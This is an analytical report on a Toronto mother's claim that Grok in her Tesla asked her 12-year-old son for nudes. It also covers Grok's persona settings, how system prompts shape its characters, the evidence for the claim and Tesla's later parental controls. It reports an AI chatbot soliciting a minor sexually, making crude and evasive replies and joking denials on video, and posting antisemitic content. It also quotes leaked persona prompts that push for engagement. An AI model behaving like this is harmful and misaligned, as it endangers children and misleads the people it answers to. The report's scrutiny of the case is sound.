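# The Tesla Grok "send nudes" report of October 2025

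## How Grok and its voices came to Tesla cars, May to October 2025

Grok is a chatbot, a program that people talk to in ordinary language by typing or speaking. It runs on a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text will continue. Grok is made by xAI, which Elon Musk launched in 2023 and which has since become part of SpaceX. Musk also runs the electric car maker Tesla, which is a separate company.

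Tesla began offering Grok in its cars in July 2025. That October, the Toronto journalist Farah Nasser said the Grok in her family's Tesla had asked her 12-year-old son to send nudes during a chat about soccer. Nasser did not record the remark, and CBC News, which reported her account, could not verify it.

Much of the mother's account depends on the car's settings. She says her son had picked a voice called Gork and that the adult content option was off. Journalists retelling her account have used "voice", "personality" and "mode" almost interchangeably, but the words refer to different controls.

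### The launch in the United States and Canada

Grok reached American Teslas in an over-the-air update, software version 2025.26. Tessie's copy of the release notes, *Version 2025.26* (2025), is dated 14 July. New cars had Grok from 12 July. Older ones needed an AMD processor, the new software, and either Wi-Fi or Tesla's $9.99 Premium Connectivity plan, according to Engadget's *Great, Grok is in cars now too*. Whether a car had an AMD processor depended mostly on its age. TechRadar's *Tesla introduces Grok AI into some of its cars* (2025) dates most AMD cars to mid-2021 or later. Intel-based cars from before January 2022 would probably not get Grok, according to InsideEVs' *Teslas Are Getting GrokAI Next Week*. Nasser's family has had its Model 3 since 2022, according to Accardi's *Tesla’s Dashboard Grok AI Makes An Inappropriate Request To Kids*.

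Drivers could use Grok without an account. Singh's *Smart Assistant 'Grok' Coming to Tesla, Demo of Grok 3 Tonight* had reported, based on pre-launch software, that Tesla was requiring drivers to sign in. By release the company had settled on a guest mode, which Tesla North's *Tesla 2025.26 Software Update* (2025) reported at the time and Tesla's support page, *Grok*, also describes. Guest mode makes the feature easy to try, but without an account there is no birth date on file that might flag the speaker as a child.

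Users start a conversation by tapping Grok in the car's app menu or holding down the voice button on the steering wheel. At launch, Grok could not steer, navigate or change the temperature; Tesla's older voice commands still handled those tasks. Singh noted that the processing happens outside the car. Tesla tells owners that xAI handles the conversations under xAI's own privacy notice and that they stay anonymous to Tesla. Mathews (2025), writing in *Fortune*, saw the free chatbot as one more way of tying Musk's businesses together and wondered who benefited more from it.

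Tesla used adult humour to promote the update from the first day, with a video in which Grok described a date with one of the company's humanoid robots in awkward detail. Only a day earlier, xAI had apologised for a series of antisemitic posts on X, the social network it owns, in which Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

Canadian owners waited another three months. In August, Tesla Oracle's *Tesla begins wide release of the 2025.26.7 update* still described Grok as delayed there. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Grok AI in Canada with 2025.38 Software Update* (2025), Grok arrived with version 2025.38, which began to roll out in the week of 9 October, and had the same processor and connectivity requirements. Canadian drivers who asked the newly installed Grok about its release got the answer that regulatory hurdles were still delaying it. This minor error is a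 reason to distrust Grok as a source on its own features. The conversation Nasser describes took place on 17 October, so the family had Grok in the car for at most about a week before it.

### Voice, personality, NSFW setting and Kids Mode

Most of what is public about the in-car menus comes from a hacker who goes by Greentheonly and reads Tesla's software before the company activates it. Singh described the hacker's screenshots in the summer of 2025. They show one drop-down menu for the voice, another for the type of assistant, and a settings button that opens two switches. The middle column of the table below is based on those screenshots. The right-hand column gives Nasser's account, as MobileSyrup (2025) and BroBible's *‘WARNING Parents’* relayed it.

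| Control | What it set | Nasser's account |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | The speaking character, such as Ara ("upbeat female"), Rex ("calm male") or Gork ("lazy male") | Gork |
| Personality | How Grok behaves, for example as Assistant, Storyteller or Therapist | Not "spicy or unhinged" |
| NSFW setting | Whether swearing and adult topics are allowed | Off |
| Kids Mode | Whether Grok is toned down for children in the car | Off |

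Gork was a voice, but MobileSyrup lists it among Grok's "personality settings", and Accardi introduces five "personalities" that are really the five voices available by that autumn, after Sal and Eve joined the original three. A reader who takes Gork for a personality will assume that the boy chose a mode of behaviour, perhaps a rude one. On Nasser's account, he chose a voice from a list, and she has complained that "lazy male" gave no hint of anything adult. Her account also implies that the NSFW setting did not lock the Gork voice, since her son could select it with the setting off.

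The personality menu was longer. Singh, in *Tesla Update 2025.20 Tear Down Reveals Grok Personalities and Icons*, listed fourteen entries from the June software:

- Assistant, Language Tutor, Storyteller, Meditation and Motivation
- Doctor and Therapist
- Kids' Stories and Kids' Trivia Games
- Argumentative, Conspiracy, Romantic, Sexy and Unhinged

Of these, Unhinged and Sexy were probably rated 18+ in October 2025, because lists from before and after that date both mark them as adult modes. Romantic, Argumentative and Motivation may have received the rating later. When Tesla brought Grok to Britain in early 2026, The Independent's *Grok AI gets a ‘sexy’ personality for UK Tesla owners* and Auto Express both listed all five as adult modes. The evidence from the summer of 2025 is much weaker. It is a list that an owner, StoneH, posted on a guitar forum in *Grok 4 (Beta) Downloaded to my Tesla*,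 which marks only Unhinged and Sexy as 18+. The list includes a "Genius" and a "Professor" that do not appear in the car's software, and it reads as though a chatbot wrote it, quite possibly Grok. Neither list puts an age limit on Assistant or Storyteller.

How the NSFW setting related to the adult personalities is also a little unclear. Autocar, testing a car in 2026, treated NSFW as a single 18+ function with the adult personalities as sub-settings. If Canadian cars already worked that way in October 2025, turning the setting off would have removed Unhinged from the menu, and Nasser's two statements (NSFW off, not in unhinged mode) would mean the same thing. The screenshots are compatible with this. Tesla Oracle's *Hacker leaks Tesla Grok UI, voice types, personas, modes, HW3 compatibility* counted only four personalities on screen, all of them tame, when the software contained fourteen.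 But the feature was unreleased, so the menu could have been short for other reasons.

Kids Mode is the murkiest of the four. There are two things the phrase could mean.

Kids mode could mean a switch. Singh describes one that would make Grok suitable for when children are in the car, EVwire mentions a choice of "NSFW or Kids mode", and InsideEVs reports that both modes worked "via a toggle". Grok's phone app does have such a switch, and Musk announced on 20 August 2025 that parents could now lock it. LatestLY's *Grok Kids Mode* (2025) covered that change, and Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, explains to parents how to set the PIN. Both of those sources concern the app, so they don't establish that the car had a lock.

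Or it could mean the two children's personalities, which later reports call Kids Story Time and Kids Trivia Game. That would resemble the app's voice chat, where users who gave an age under 18 could choose only those two modes, according to *Grok and @grok on X* by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families.

The difference affects how to read Nasser's statement that Kids Mode was off. If Kids Mode was a general switch, the family had left off a safeguard that would have covered a chat about soccer. If the term meant the two personalities, the car had only stories and quizzes for children, with no children's version of open conversation to turn on. The pre-launch screenshots suggest a general switch, but Greentheonly had not been able to run the feature, and none of these reports describes the menus of a Canadian car in October 2025.

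### Where Gork came from

The Gork voice began with a typing error. In the spring of 2025, Musk tried to summon Grok in a thread on X to check a fact, but typed "@gork" instead of "@grok". A parody account with that name followed, posting as a slow-witted version of the chatbot. Social Media Today reported the story at the time but could not say whether Musk was behind the account, though he changed his own display name to "Gorklon Rust". Gork then became a voice option in the Grok app, where it was already described as "lazy male voice".

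By the summer, Tesla's software included the Gork voice and its two-word label, alongside Ara and Rex. Gork had been a comic character before it came to the cars. Social Media Today described it as "taking a more Neanderthal approach to queries", referring to its answers rather than its sound. A parent scrolling through the car's menu would have seen only the label.

### How one model plays many characters

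xAI does not need to build a separate model for each character. The usual tool is a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that a developer gives the chatbot before the user speaks. In outline it works like this:

1. A developer trains one language model. Conversations do not change it afterwards.
2. For each character, the developer writes a block of instructions in plain English.
3. When a user picks a character and starts talking, the software places that block at the top of the text that it sends to the model and puts the user's words underneath.
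4. The model produces a reply piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of everything above it, instructions included.
5. The user hears the reply in the chosen voice. The software adds the exchange to the running text and sends the whole of it back to the model at the next turn.

Swapping the block in the second step changes the character but not the model. The conversation so far also affects each reply, so if it has turned jokey or combative, later replies will tend to be too.

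News reports first made examples of such blocks public on 18 August 2025, according to the OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas*. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for a range of personas, including a romantic anime companion named Ani, a doctor, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist's instructions begin, "You have an ELEVATED and WILD voice. You are a crazy conspiracist." They describe a character who likes fringe websites and sincerely believes its own theories, and they tell the model to "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." Social Media Today also quoted from the instructions for an "unhinged" comedian.

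Those two opening sentences show why a choice of voice can change what the model says. The first is about delivery and the second is about beliefs, and the model receives them together. A voice menu could select only a sound, so that Ara and Gork would say the same words in different tones, or it could also add a few lines of character description, which would change the words. A model told to be a lazy, irreverent man will draw on how such men talk in its training text, including things the person who wrote the instructions never considered. Gork's history as a joke character makes the second design more plausible in its case, though this is an inference.

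After Grok's antisemitic posts in July, xAI ran ablations, removing instructions one at a time to see which caused the trouble. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the company's findings (Willison, 2025), which list among the causes an instruction to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". That instruction doesn't mention Jews or Hitler, but xAI said that it and two others led Grok to set aside its "core values" in some circumstances to give an engaging answer. PolitiFact attributed the posts to Grok's training material as well as its instructions.

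The same mechanism makes it hard to know what an "off" switch does. The NSFW setting might have hidden menu entries, filtered replies before anyone heard them, or added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to avoid adult content. Such an instruction makes adult replies less likely but doesn't rule them out. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. Tesla and xAI have not made public which method they used in the car.

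The August prompts are for personas other than Gork. Several share names with options on Tesla's personality menu (Conspiracy, Doctor, Therapist, Unhinged), but that does not establish that the cars used the same prompts. Gork's prompt in the car, if the voice had one, remains unknown.

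## The conversation of 17 October 2025 and the evidence for it

Almost everything public about the drive comes from Nasser. She described it in a TikTok caption, in an interview with CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, and in a direct message to BroBible. Other outlets based their versions on these accounts. The versions agree on the main events but differ on some details, a few of which affect how credible the story is.

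### The drive home from school

Nasser was driving the family's Tesla. Her 12-year-old son, her 10-year-old daughter and her daughter's 10-year-old friend were with her, according to Daily Hive's *Canadian journalist calls out Grok AI chatbot for NSFW request to her kids*. Landymore left out the friend when retelling CBC's story for the technology site Futurism.

The children were trying out Grok. Accardi gives the clearest order of events. The boy asked how much sugar was in his sister's dessert, and Grok answered normally. He then switched the voice to Gork and asked whether Cristiano Ronaldo or Lionel Messi was the better soccer player. Grok favoured Ronaldo, which pleased the boy, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Accused of Asking Nudes From Minor*. Nasser says that soon afterwards Grok asked her son, "Why don't you send me some nudes?"

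Landymore adds that Grok had begun trash-talking Messi and that the boy joined in. Most retellings leave this out, so the request seems to come abruptly during a polite chat about soccer. If Landymore is right, the conversation was already full of jokes and insults, which would have made Grok more likely to continue in that tone, although the boy's making fun of Messi did not invite a sexual remark.

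The exact wording that most outlets quote comes from the CBC interview and is Nasser's recollection of what she heard while driving. It differs a little from her caption, which she apparently wrote soon after the drive. The quoted sentence is a question, while the caption says only that Grok "told my child to send nudes", which describes an order.

The date is less certain than the order of events. A news aggregator gives 17 October, but none of the journalists named here gives a day. Landymore placed the drive "earlier this month" and Accardi "last month", which fits October if Landymore wrote in October and Accardi in November. Canadian cars began to receive Grok only in the week of 9 October. The 17th was a Friday, which is consistent with a school run, but so are several other days that month. The posting date of the TikTok video would probably establish the date, because the caption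 says the incident "just happened".

### The settings and the "lazy male" label

Nasser said that the NSFW setting and Kids Mode were both off and that Grok was not in a "spicy or unhinged" mode. According to IBTimes UK, she also said that her son was using a default personality with a lazy male voice. That description matches Gork, which was a voice. Personalities were on a separate menu, with entries such as Assistant and Storyteller, and none of these reports names one of them.

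Her main complaint to CBC was about the menu. "'Lazy male' doesn't describe Gork," she said, adding that a label such as "R-rated" or "spicy" would have kept her son from pressing the button. The complaint is reasonable, because the other voices on Accardi's list are labelled calm, smooth, upbeat and soothing, and a parent would naturally read "lazy" as another description of how a voice sounds. Wiltshire (2026), in *Tesla’s Grok is the best AI assistant I’ve ever used*, tried the British version and described one of the voices, probably Gork, as a comedy character "meant to sound stoned". An adult might have noticed the joke after listening for a minute, but not from reading the label.

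Her criticism assumes that the voice caused the remark. The contrast with the sugar question suggests that it did, if an ordinary voice answered that question, as Accardi's account implies. But this compares only one question about dessert with one conversation about soccer, and the subject and mood changed along with the voice.

### The video from the garage

Nasser was driving, so she did not record the conversation. When she reached the garage, she sent the children inside and began filming herself talking to Grok to see whether it would happen again. Daily Hive has the fullest account of what followed.

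She asked Grok to recall what it had told her children about Ronaldo and Messi, rather than restarting the soccer debate. It replied, "That's impossible to know, you weirdo." When she asked again, Grok blamed an "evil twin" named Ronaldo and made a homophobic remark about football. It then proposed going out for chicken wings, flirting with the waitress and drunkenly rating strangers out of ten.

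Nasser then asked more specifically, "You asked me something before… to send you something. What was it?" Grok answered, "A nude, probably." She asked why, and Grok gave a crude answer about being sexually aroused. She told it that it had been talking to a 10-year-old. Grok denied making the request and called it illegal, added an exception for role-play, and ended the sentence by telling her not to. When she insisted, it suggested there had been a typo and it had wanted a "newt", since it was "into lizards".

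The video had more than 3 million views according to BroBible's *‘WARNING Parents’: Kids Debate Messi Vs. Ronaldo In A Tesla*, 3.4 million according to Daily Hive and over 4.5 million according to IBTimes UK. The counts presumably differ because the outlets checked on different days.

### Errors in the coverage

Some of the confusion about the boy's age comes from the video, in which Nasser speaks of a "10-year-old". Her son, to whom she says Grok addressed the request, was 12. The two girls were 10, so she may have been thinking of them, or she may have misspoken in anger. Daily Hive printed both ages without comment.

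The first IBTimes UK article makes a more serious error under its headline, where it says Grok asked for nudes "despite child-safe settings being switched on". According to Nasser, Kids Mode and the adult setting were both off, so the article wrongly implies that a child filter failed when none was on.

The same article reports that Grok claimed to be in "unhinged" mode. Neither Daily Hive nor BroBible quotes such a line, and the claim conflicts with what Nasser told BroBible. Even if Grok did say it, the remark would be poor evidence of the setting, because the character had just blamed an evil twin.

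IBTimes UK's *Outraged Mum Blasts Elon Musk's AI 'Grok'* combines two events. It describes a "reconstructed exchange" in the garage in which Grok reportedly said that a child should send nudes. In the replies Daily Hive quotes, Grok answers an adult's questions about a request she says it made earlier, and doesn't ask anyone for nudes. BroBible reported the video more closely but cut the end of the role-play sentence, where Grok tells her not to, which makes a bad reply look somewhat worse.

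Landymore says the boy was using "the default version of the bot", and IBTimes UK attributes a similar description to Nasser. Accardi says the boy changed the voice to Gork, but the personality may well have stayed at its default.

### What the filmed replies prove

CBC could not verify the conversation, according to MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes*. Neither company answered CBC's questions about it. These reports also don't quote any of the three children, which leaves the mother's testimony and the video as the evidence for the conversation.

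Grok's apparent confession in the video does little to show whether the family's story is accurate. Nasser asks what Grok wanted, and Grok names what the family says it asked for, but her question already implied that it had asked for something to be sent. "Send nudes" is a stock phrase of online humour, and a character built on crude jokes would be quite likely to finish the sentence that way even if it had no record of the earlier chat. Grok would probably have given much the same answer whether or not the story was accurate.

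In the replies that Daily Hive and BroBible quote, Grok gave no details that Nasser had not supplied. Her question had already named both Ronaldo and Messi. A new detail, such as the dessert or which player Grok had preferred, would have made genuine recall easier to recognise.

The denial is equally weak evidence. When someone accuses a joker of something dreadful, a language model is likely to continue with a denial followed by a bad pun. One viewer asked, "Why is it able to lie?", but the denial doesn't show that Grok knew what it had said and hid it. Anyone who discounts the denial for this reason has to discount the confession too.

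The video does show how Grok behaved with an adult in that car shortly after the drive. It was insulting and sexual within a few exchanges, and by Nasser's account the NSFW setting was off. Her questions were leading, but they became sexual only after Grok introduced the subject. When she told Grok that a child had been speaking to it, it kept joking, though she was describing an earlier speaker, not saying that a child was listening now. Still, a chatbot that talks this way to the mother is considerably more likely to have said something similar to her son than one that stays polite. This is indirect support, but it is the best evidence for her account apart from her word.

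### Whether Grok remembered the earlier chat

Grok could have drawn on the alleged request when it told Nasser "A nude, probably" if the boy's conversation was still open, because the request would still have been in the model's context. In a new conversation, the request would have been absent unless Grok had some separate memory.

In March 2026, Wiltshire found that Grok kept nothing between sessions, so a language lesson could not resume where it had stopped. That test took place in Britain five months later, on newer software, but Tesla had no obvious reason to remove such a feature in the meantime. It therefore seems unlikely that Grok was drawing on an earlier session, though it was quite possibly drawing on an earlier part of the same one, since Nasser began filming soon after she parked. No outlet reported whether she or the children had closed Grok in between.

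Tesla also lets users sign in and sync their Grok history across devices. The model does not necessarily read that history at the start of a new chat, but it could have served as evidence. If the family had signed in, the soccer conversation might have been saved in an account, where Nasser or CBC could have looked it up. In guest mode there would be no account to check. None of the reports mentions a saved history or whether anyone looked for one. xAI processed the conversation and may have kept its own copy, but Tesla says chats are not linked to the user or the vehicle, which suggests that the right one would have been hard to find.

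### Mishearing, mistaken settings and invention

Grok might have misheard the boy. In an older type of voice assistant, one program turns speech into text, a language model answers the text, and another program reads the answer aloud, so an error in the transcription can affect the whole conversation. Grok apparently uses a single model that takes in speech and produces it. *Introducing the Grok Voice Agent API in partnership with xAI*, a post by LiveKit, which makes software for live audio, describes the model in the apps and in Teslas as "voice-to-voice". xAI's *Grok Voice Agent API* (2025) confirms that the cars use the same technology as the product xAI launched on 17 December. xAI may have changed the system in the two months between the drive and the launch.

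A single model can still misinterpret a sound, especially with three children talking in a moving car. But mishearing could explain only why the conversation turned sexual, and Grok would still have asked for nudes. LiveKit also says that the model picks up tone as well as words, so a boy's joking manner could have shaped the replies through his tone as well. The same ability might in principle let a model detect that a speaker sounds like a child, but neither LiveKit nor xAI claims that Grok does this.

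The family could instead have misheard Grok, since "news" sounds close to "nudes" and Nasser was driving. But "Why don't you send me some news?" would be an odd thing to say in an argument about Messi, and Grok readily talked about nudes in the filmed replies.

A mistake about the settings is harder to rule out. The boy chose the voice while his mother watched the road, and he could have changed another setting by accident. None of these outlets reported seeing the settings screen. When Wiltshire tested Grok in the British car, Unhinged became "extremely sweary, extremely quickly", and Sexy went straight into explicit descriptions without encouragement. The replies that Daily Hive quotes are tamer, which fits Nasser's claim that the adult personalities were off. But the comparison is rough, because the software differed and the journalists may have left out the worst of the language.

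The remaining possibility is that Nasser exaggerated or invented the remark. Landymore calls her "a pretty trustworthy source" because she is a former journalist and news anchor. That career gives her a reputation to protect, but she could still have misremembered the exact words. Her conduct is stronger evidence for her account. She went back to Grok with a camera as soon as she had parked, and she wrote that she wished she had taped the original. She also acknowledged to CBC that Kids Mode was off, a detail that someone inventing the story would have had good reason to leave out.

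### Attempts to repeat the exchange

None of these outlets reported repeating the soccer conversation in a Canadian Tesla with Gork selected. Nasser's own attempt didn't repeat it either, because she asked questions about the first conversation. The viewers quoted by Daily Hive and BroBible were alarmed rather than doubtful, and neither outlet quotes a Tesla owner who disputed her account. InsideEVs' *‘Ain’t No Way It Said That’: Tesla Driver Uses Grok* reports that other Grok clips met disbelief, but those came from people deliberately provoking Grok's "unhinged" mode for an audience.

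A real fault in a language model may be hard to reproduce, because the same words can draw different replies on different occasions. If Grok made such a remark in one of every thousand conversations like the boy's, a tester who held a hundred such conversations would have about a 90 per cent chance of never hearing it. A tester would need roughly 300 conversations without the remark to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in a hundred. Yet xAI counted Grok in "millions of vehicles" by December 2025, and at that scale a one-in-a-thousand reply would reach many families.

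A fair test would also need the voice, the settings and the model as they were in October 2025. xAI can change the model on its servers without the owner noticing, so a test on a later version would be weak evidence of what Grok said that afternoon.

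## Responses to the report and changes to the cars, October 2025 to late 2026

### Replies from the companies and the Canadian government

xAI answered reporters' questions about Nasser's account with three words: "Legacy media lies." CBC received them in what appeared to be an automated message, as MobileSyrup reported, and Daily Hive got the same reply from the company's media department. Tesla did not answer CBC at all. BroBible emailed both companies and reported no reply from either.

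xAI seems to have sent this phrase whatever the question was. Fortune (2026) reported the same automated response in January, when the subject was sexualised images that Grok had generated on X. Those images were public, and X did not deny that they existed. So although the reply to CBC reads like a denial, it is no evidence that anyone at xAI had looked into the soccer conversation, let alone disputed it. Tesla's silence is about as uninformative, because the company reportedly disbanded its press department years ago.

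Neither company appears to have commented on the case since, nor does Musk. *Wyoming Woman Joins Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's xAI* (Datta, 2026) reproduces the nearest thing to a comment, a post about images that Musk made on X on 14 January 2026. He wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "Literally zero", and argued that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" but acts only on users' requests. Even if that defence works for images, it would not apply to Nasser's account, in which a boy was talking about soccer and had not asked for anything sexual.

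The office of Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, may have responded. According to Ground News' *Toronto Mother Alleges Tesla's Grok Asked Her 12-Year-Old for Nude Photos*, an aggregator's summary of other outlets' stories, the country's "Artificial Intelligence Ministry" said that it takes the reports seriously. The summary quotes no official and does not say which outlet got the reply. It is also wrong on at least one point, since it says Nasser filmed "parts of the exchange" when she filmed only her own questions afterwards. The reply, which promised nothing, is plausible because a minister's office would say the same about almost any such story.

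Canadian officials made two further statements about Grok in 2026, both about images rather than its voice assistant in cars. Solomon's January statement, which BetaKit's *Grok’s non-consensual sexual images highlight gaps in Canada’s deepfake laws* covered, dealt with sexual deepfakes and mentioned a bill to extend the law on intimate images to them. In June, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) issued a statement on an investigation into Grok's image generator.

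### The OECD's incident entry

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor that collects news stories about AI and sorts them by whether harm happened or only might have. Its entry, *Tesla Grok AI Chatbot Solicits Nudes from 12-Year-Old in Toronto*, classifies the event as an "AI Incident", the category for harm that has happened. The entry lists the harm as psychological, reputational and related to human or fundamental rights, and the affected parties as children and business.

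The OECD monitor's entry is based on news articles that rely on Nasser's account, and it is not official confirmation of that account. A label marks the entry's summary and reasoning as AI-generated, and a disclaimer warns readers not to report the monitor's information as the official view of the OECD or its members.

The reasoning is also stated with more certainty than the reporting supports. The summary says Grok "reportedly" solicited photos, but the next paragraph drops the word and states that the chatbot's use "directly led to harm", including distress to the children. Nasser described her own disgust, but the coverage doesn't quote the children. The entry counts the remark as a failure because Grok made it with the adult setting off, but omits that Kids Mode was off too. Someone counting AI incidents could reasonably include the case as an allegation, but it would be a mistake to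 cite the entry as a second source for the remark.

### Who was responsible

xAI's terms of service give the company its best answer. They state that Grok is "not directed" to children under 13 and that users aged 13 to 17 need permission from a parent or guardian. All three children in the car were too young. Accardi, whose article is otherwise hard on the product, brought up the age rules "to be fair". By Nasser's own account Kids Mode was off, and she was sitting in the car while the children talked to Grok. Kevin Andrews, a tech blogger who discussed the case with the Canadian radio station VOCM, advised parents to check what safety features a chatbot has before letting children use it.

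The age limit explains less than it seems to. If the boy had been 13 and had his mother's permission, the terms would have allowed the conversation, but a request for nudes would have been no more acceptable.

The car did not require an account or ask users to state their age, so a child could start talking to Grok. Common Sense Media found that Grok in general had minimal means of identifying minors. This is a serious weakness for a child alone in a car, but it matters less here because Nasser knew her son's age and let him use Grok anyway. An age check at sign-in would only have confirmed that the account holder, Nasser, was an adult.

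What she lacked was information about Grok, and here Andrews's advice runs into trouble. When BroBible looked at Tesla's support pages after the incident, they mentioned no parental controls for Grok and no filters to keep adult content from minors. A parent who did the checking would have learned from Tesla that the personalities ranged "from Storyteller to Unhinged", which is a hint of sorts, but not that a Kids Mode existed. Even a regulator may have missed it. eSafety, Australia's online safety agency, tells the public that Grok has "no content filters for young people", although the phone app has a Kids Mode. (The guidance may simply be older than the feature.)

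The claim that Grok is not meant for under-13s is also hard to reconcile with a menu that offers children's stories and a trivia game. Both were in the software before the American launch, and by 2026 Tesla was presenting them to British owners as modes for younger passengers. Wiltshire thought they might keep "very young kids" quiet during a drive. xAI could reply that children should use only those two modes. That would be coherent, but it would require some barrier between them and the rest of the menu, and by Nasser's account a 12-year-old reached Gork by picking a name from a list.

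Her complaint about the "lazy male" label is harder to judge because it depends on what went wrong. If xAI wrote Gork as a crude character, the label was misleading and a better one might well have stopped the boy. If xAI never intended the remark, an accurate label would not have mentioned it, and the complaint should be about the model's safeguards instead. The replies Nasser filmed make it more likely that xAI intended Gork's generally crude manner, but they don't show whether anyone meant the character to ask users for nudes.

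The argument about Kids Mode has a similar gap. A chatbot shouldn't need a children's setting to keep it from asking its user for nude photographs, though parents can fairly expect such a setting to remove swearing, frightening subjects and much else that adults might want. Even an adult could expect not to be asked for nudes with the "not safe for work" (NSFW) setting off. Kids Mode being off therefore counts only a little against Nasser, provided she was right that the NSFW setting was also off. If she was wrong, the companies' case becomes much stronger, because the family would have been using Grok with its adult option on.

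If her account is accurate, most of the responsibility lies with the companies, though how to divide it between them is less clear. xAI makes the model and processes the conversations. Tesla put the model in a family car, let people use it without an account and wrote support pages that left out the children's setting. Owners had bought the car from Tesla, and many of them had probably never read xAI's terms.

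### New countries and new abilities in 2026

Tesla has not linked any of its later changes to Nasser's account, and most of them have no particular bearing on children.

In February 2026 Tesla began releasing Grok in Britain and elsewhere in Europe, with software version 2026.2.6. The Independent listed seven standard personalities, two for children and five for adults. Auto Express called the adult ones "18+ rated NSFW modes". The age ratings are a bit odd. When Wiltshire tried Motivation, one of the adult personalities, it told him to do 20 press-ups. Conspiracy, which had no age rating, told him that electric cars were a plot by the global elite.

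The voices in The Independent's list have short descriptions of the kind Nasser objected to but no ratings, so an age rating on a personality would not have helped a boy choosing a voice. WhichCar, reporting on the Australian release, described the same three groups of personalities and noted that Tesla had not explained how it moderates the adult ones while someone is driving.

In Wiltshire's test in March, something cut Sexy mode off fairly quickly when it drifted towards "a pretty dark corner". He was an adult using an adult mode, so the test shows only that the British car had some limit at the time.

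By early 2026 Grok could also set and change navigation destinations. It could do this only in the Assistant personality, according to *Version 2026.2.6.5*, Tessie's copy of Tesla's release notes. Wiltshire found that Assistant was the default and that the other modes lost their connection to the car. This gives drivers a practical reason to leave Grok in its tamest personality, though it probably matters little to a bored child.

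The spring software, version 2026.14.3, added a wake phrase. Tessie's *Version 2026.20* (2026) records that once an owner turns the option on in Grok's settings, anyone can start a conversation by saying "Hey Grok". The older methods, the touchscreen and the steering wheel button, let the driver more or less control when Grok was listening. With the phrase enabled, a passenger could presumably start Grok without reaching for anything.

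In July, Grok gained control of some of the car's functions. Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update* reported that Grok could now make phone calls, play music, adjust the climate and open the glovebox, and described this as the piece that had been missing since the launch. The same update was to bring Grok to all of Europe, according to *特斯拉公布2026年夏季软件更新* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

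In September, Tesla let subscribers to SuperGrok Heavy, one of xAI's paid plans, order food, manage calendars and prepare work documents by talking to the car, according to The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026). Days later, Tesla switched Grok on in Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Jordan. Schock's *Tesla startet Grok in Israel, VAE, Saudi-Arabien und mehr* (2026) reported that owners there needed no Grok or xAI account. Tesla was therefore still launching Grok in new countries without asking users to identify themselves nearly a year after Nasser's drive.

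### Parental Controls without a Grok switch

The change closest to Nasser's concerns came with version 2026.20, which Tessie dates to 30 May 2026. It let owners use the car's Parental Controls to block the web browser, Theater (video streaming) and Arcade (games), but not Grok. The same update brought Grok to Taiwan, the Philippines, India, Colombia, Thailand and Singapore, according to the release notes that TeslaMagz published.

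The new controls match what other parents had been asking for more closely than they match Nasser's complaint. Daily Citizen, the news site of the American Christian group Focus on the Family, reported on a mother named Lindsey who wanted Tesla to offer fuller parental controls. She was worried about children using the car's internet access, and advised parents not to let them wait alone in a Tesla and to have everyone get out while it charges. A browser lock directly addresses that worry. It is also unknown whether her campaign influenced Tesla.

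Tesla's *Safety &amp; Security Settings*, a chapter of the Model X manual as it stood in August 2026, gives the full list of what Parental Controls can do. With the car in Park, a parent chooses from the list and sets a PIN. The options are:

- a cap on the car's speed
- gentler acceleration
- a lock that keeps safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on
- a phone alert when someone starts driving between 11 pm and 4 am
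- blocks on Browser, Theater and Arcade

Most of these settings are for parents who lend the car to a teenager. The last group suits younger children, but mainly in a parked car, since films and games on the main screen are for when nobody is driving. The chapter also describes a separate PIN for the glovebox. None of the listed settings cover Grok, which works while the car is moving.

According to this copy of the manual, which comes from Tesla's Chinese website, features vary by market, so a Grok switch could exist elsewhere. The release notes make that unlikely. Teslascope's *Update Rollout*, which tracks software installations, has the notes for a version that reached cars in Austria, France and Germany in late August. They describe Grok at length but list only Browser, Theater and Arcade under Parental Controls.

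The summer software added another control with children in mind, a lock for the rear screen. Electrek explained that children can watch the screen while only the people in front can change what is playing. The notes don't mention any link between the lock and Grok, so a child can probably still talk to Grok when the screen is locked.

A parent who wanted to keep a child from using Grok in the car in autumn 2026 therefore had few good options. Leaving "Hey Grok" off would help a little. Cutting the car's internet connection would stop Grok, but also everything else that uses the connection. The phone app does have a lockable Kids Mode, according to Internet Matters.

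### Gork and the NSFW setting since October 2025

It is unclear whether Tesla changed the Gork voice. The Independent's list of voices for Britain (Ara, Eve, Leo, Rex and Sal) omits Gork, which could mean that Tesla had dropped it, at least from European cars. But the list is weak evidence of removal, because it evidently didn't match the British car that Wiltshire drove the following month. The Independent describes Leo as a British man, whereas Wiltshire found that the only British accent belonged to a woman. He also heard a comedy voice that was probably Gork, although he doesn't name it.

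Even if the comedy voice was Gork, the label beside it is still unknown, because Wiltshire doesn't quote one. The NSFW setting is also unclear, because Auto Express used the term for a group of personalities, which could reflect a redesign or just a journalist's shorthand.

Release notes are unlikely to show whether Tesla has renamed Gork or changed what the NSFW setting blocks. The notes from late August 2026 don't name any voices, and they still describe the choice as "ranging from Storyteller to Unhinged", the same phrase as on Tesla's support page.

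## Tests of Grok with minors and the rules for chatbots in cars, 2025 to 2026

A few weeks after Nasser's drive, Common Sense Media began testing how Grok behaves with teenagers. Its testers used accounts set up for users aged 13 to 17 from November 2025 until 22 January 2026. They tested the phone app, the website and the @grok account on X, but not Grok in a Tesla. The results are probably the most detailed public evidence on Grok and minors, but they are only indirect evidence about what Nasser reported.

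### How Common Sense Media tested Grok

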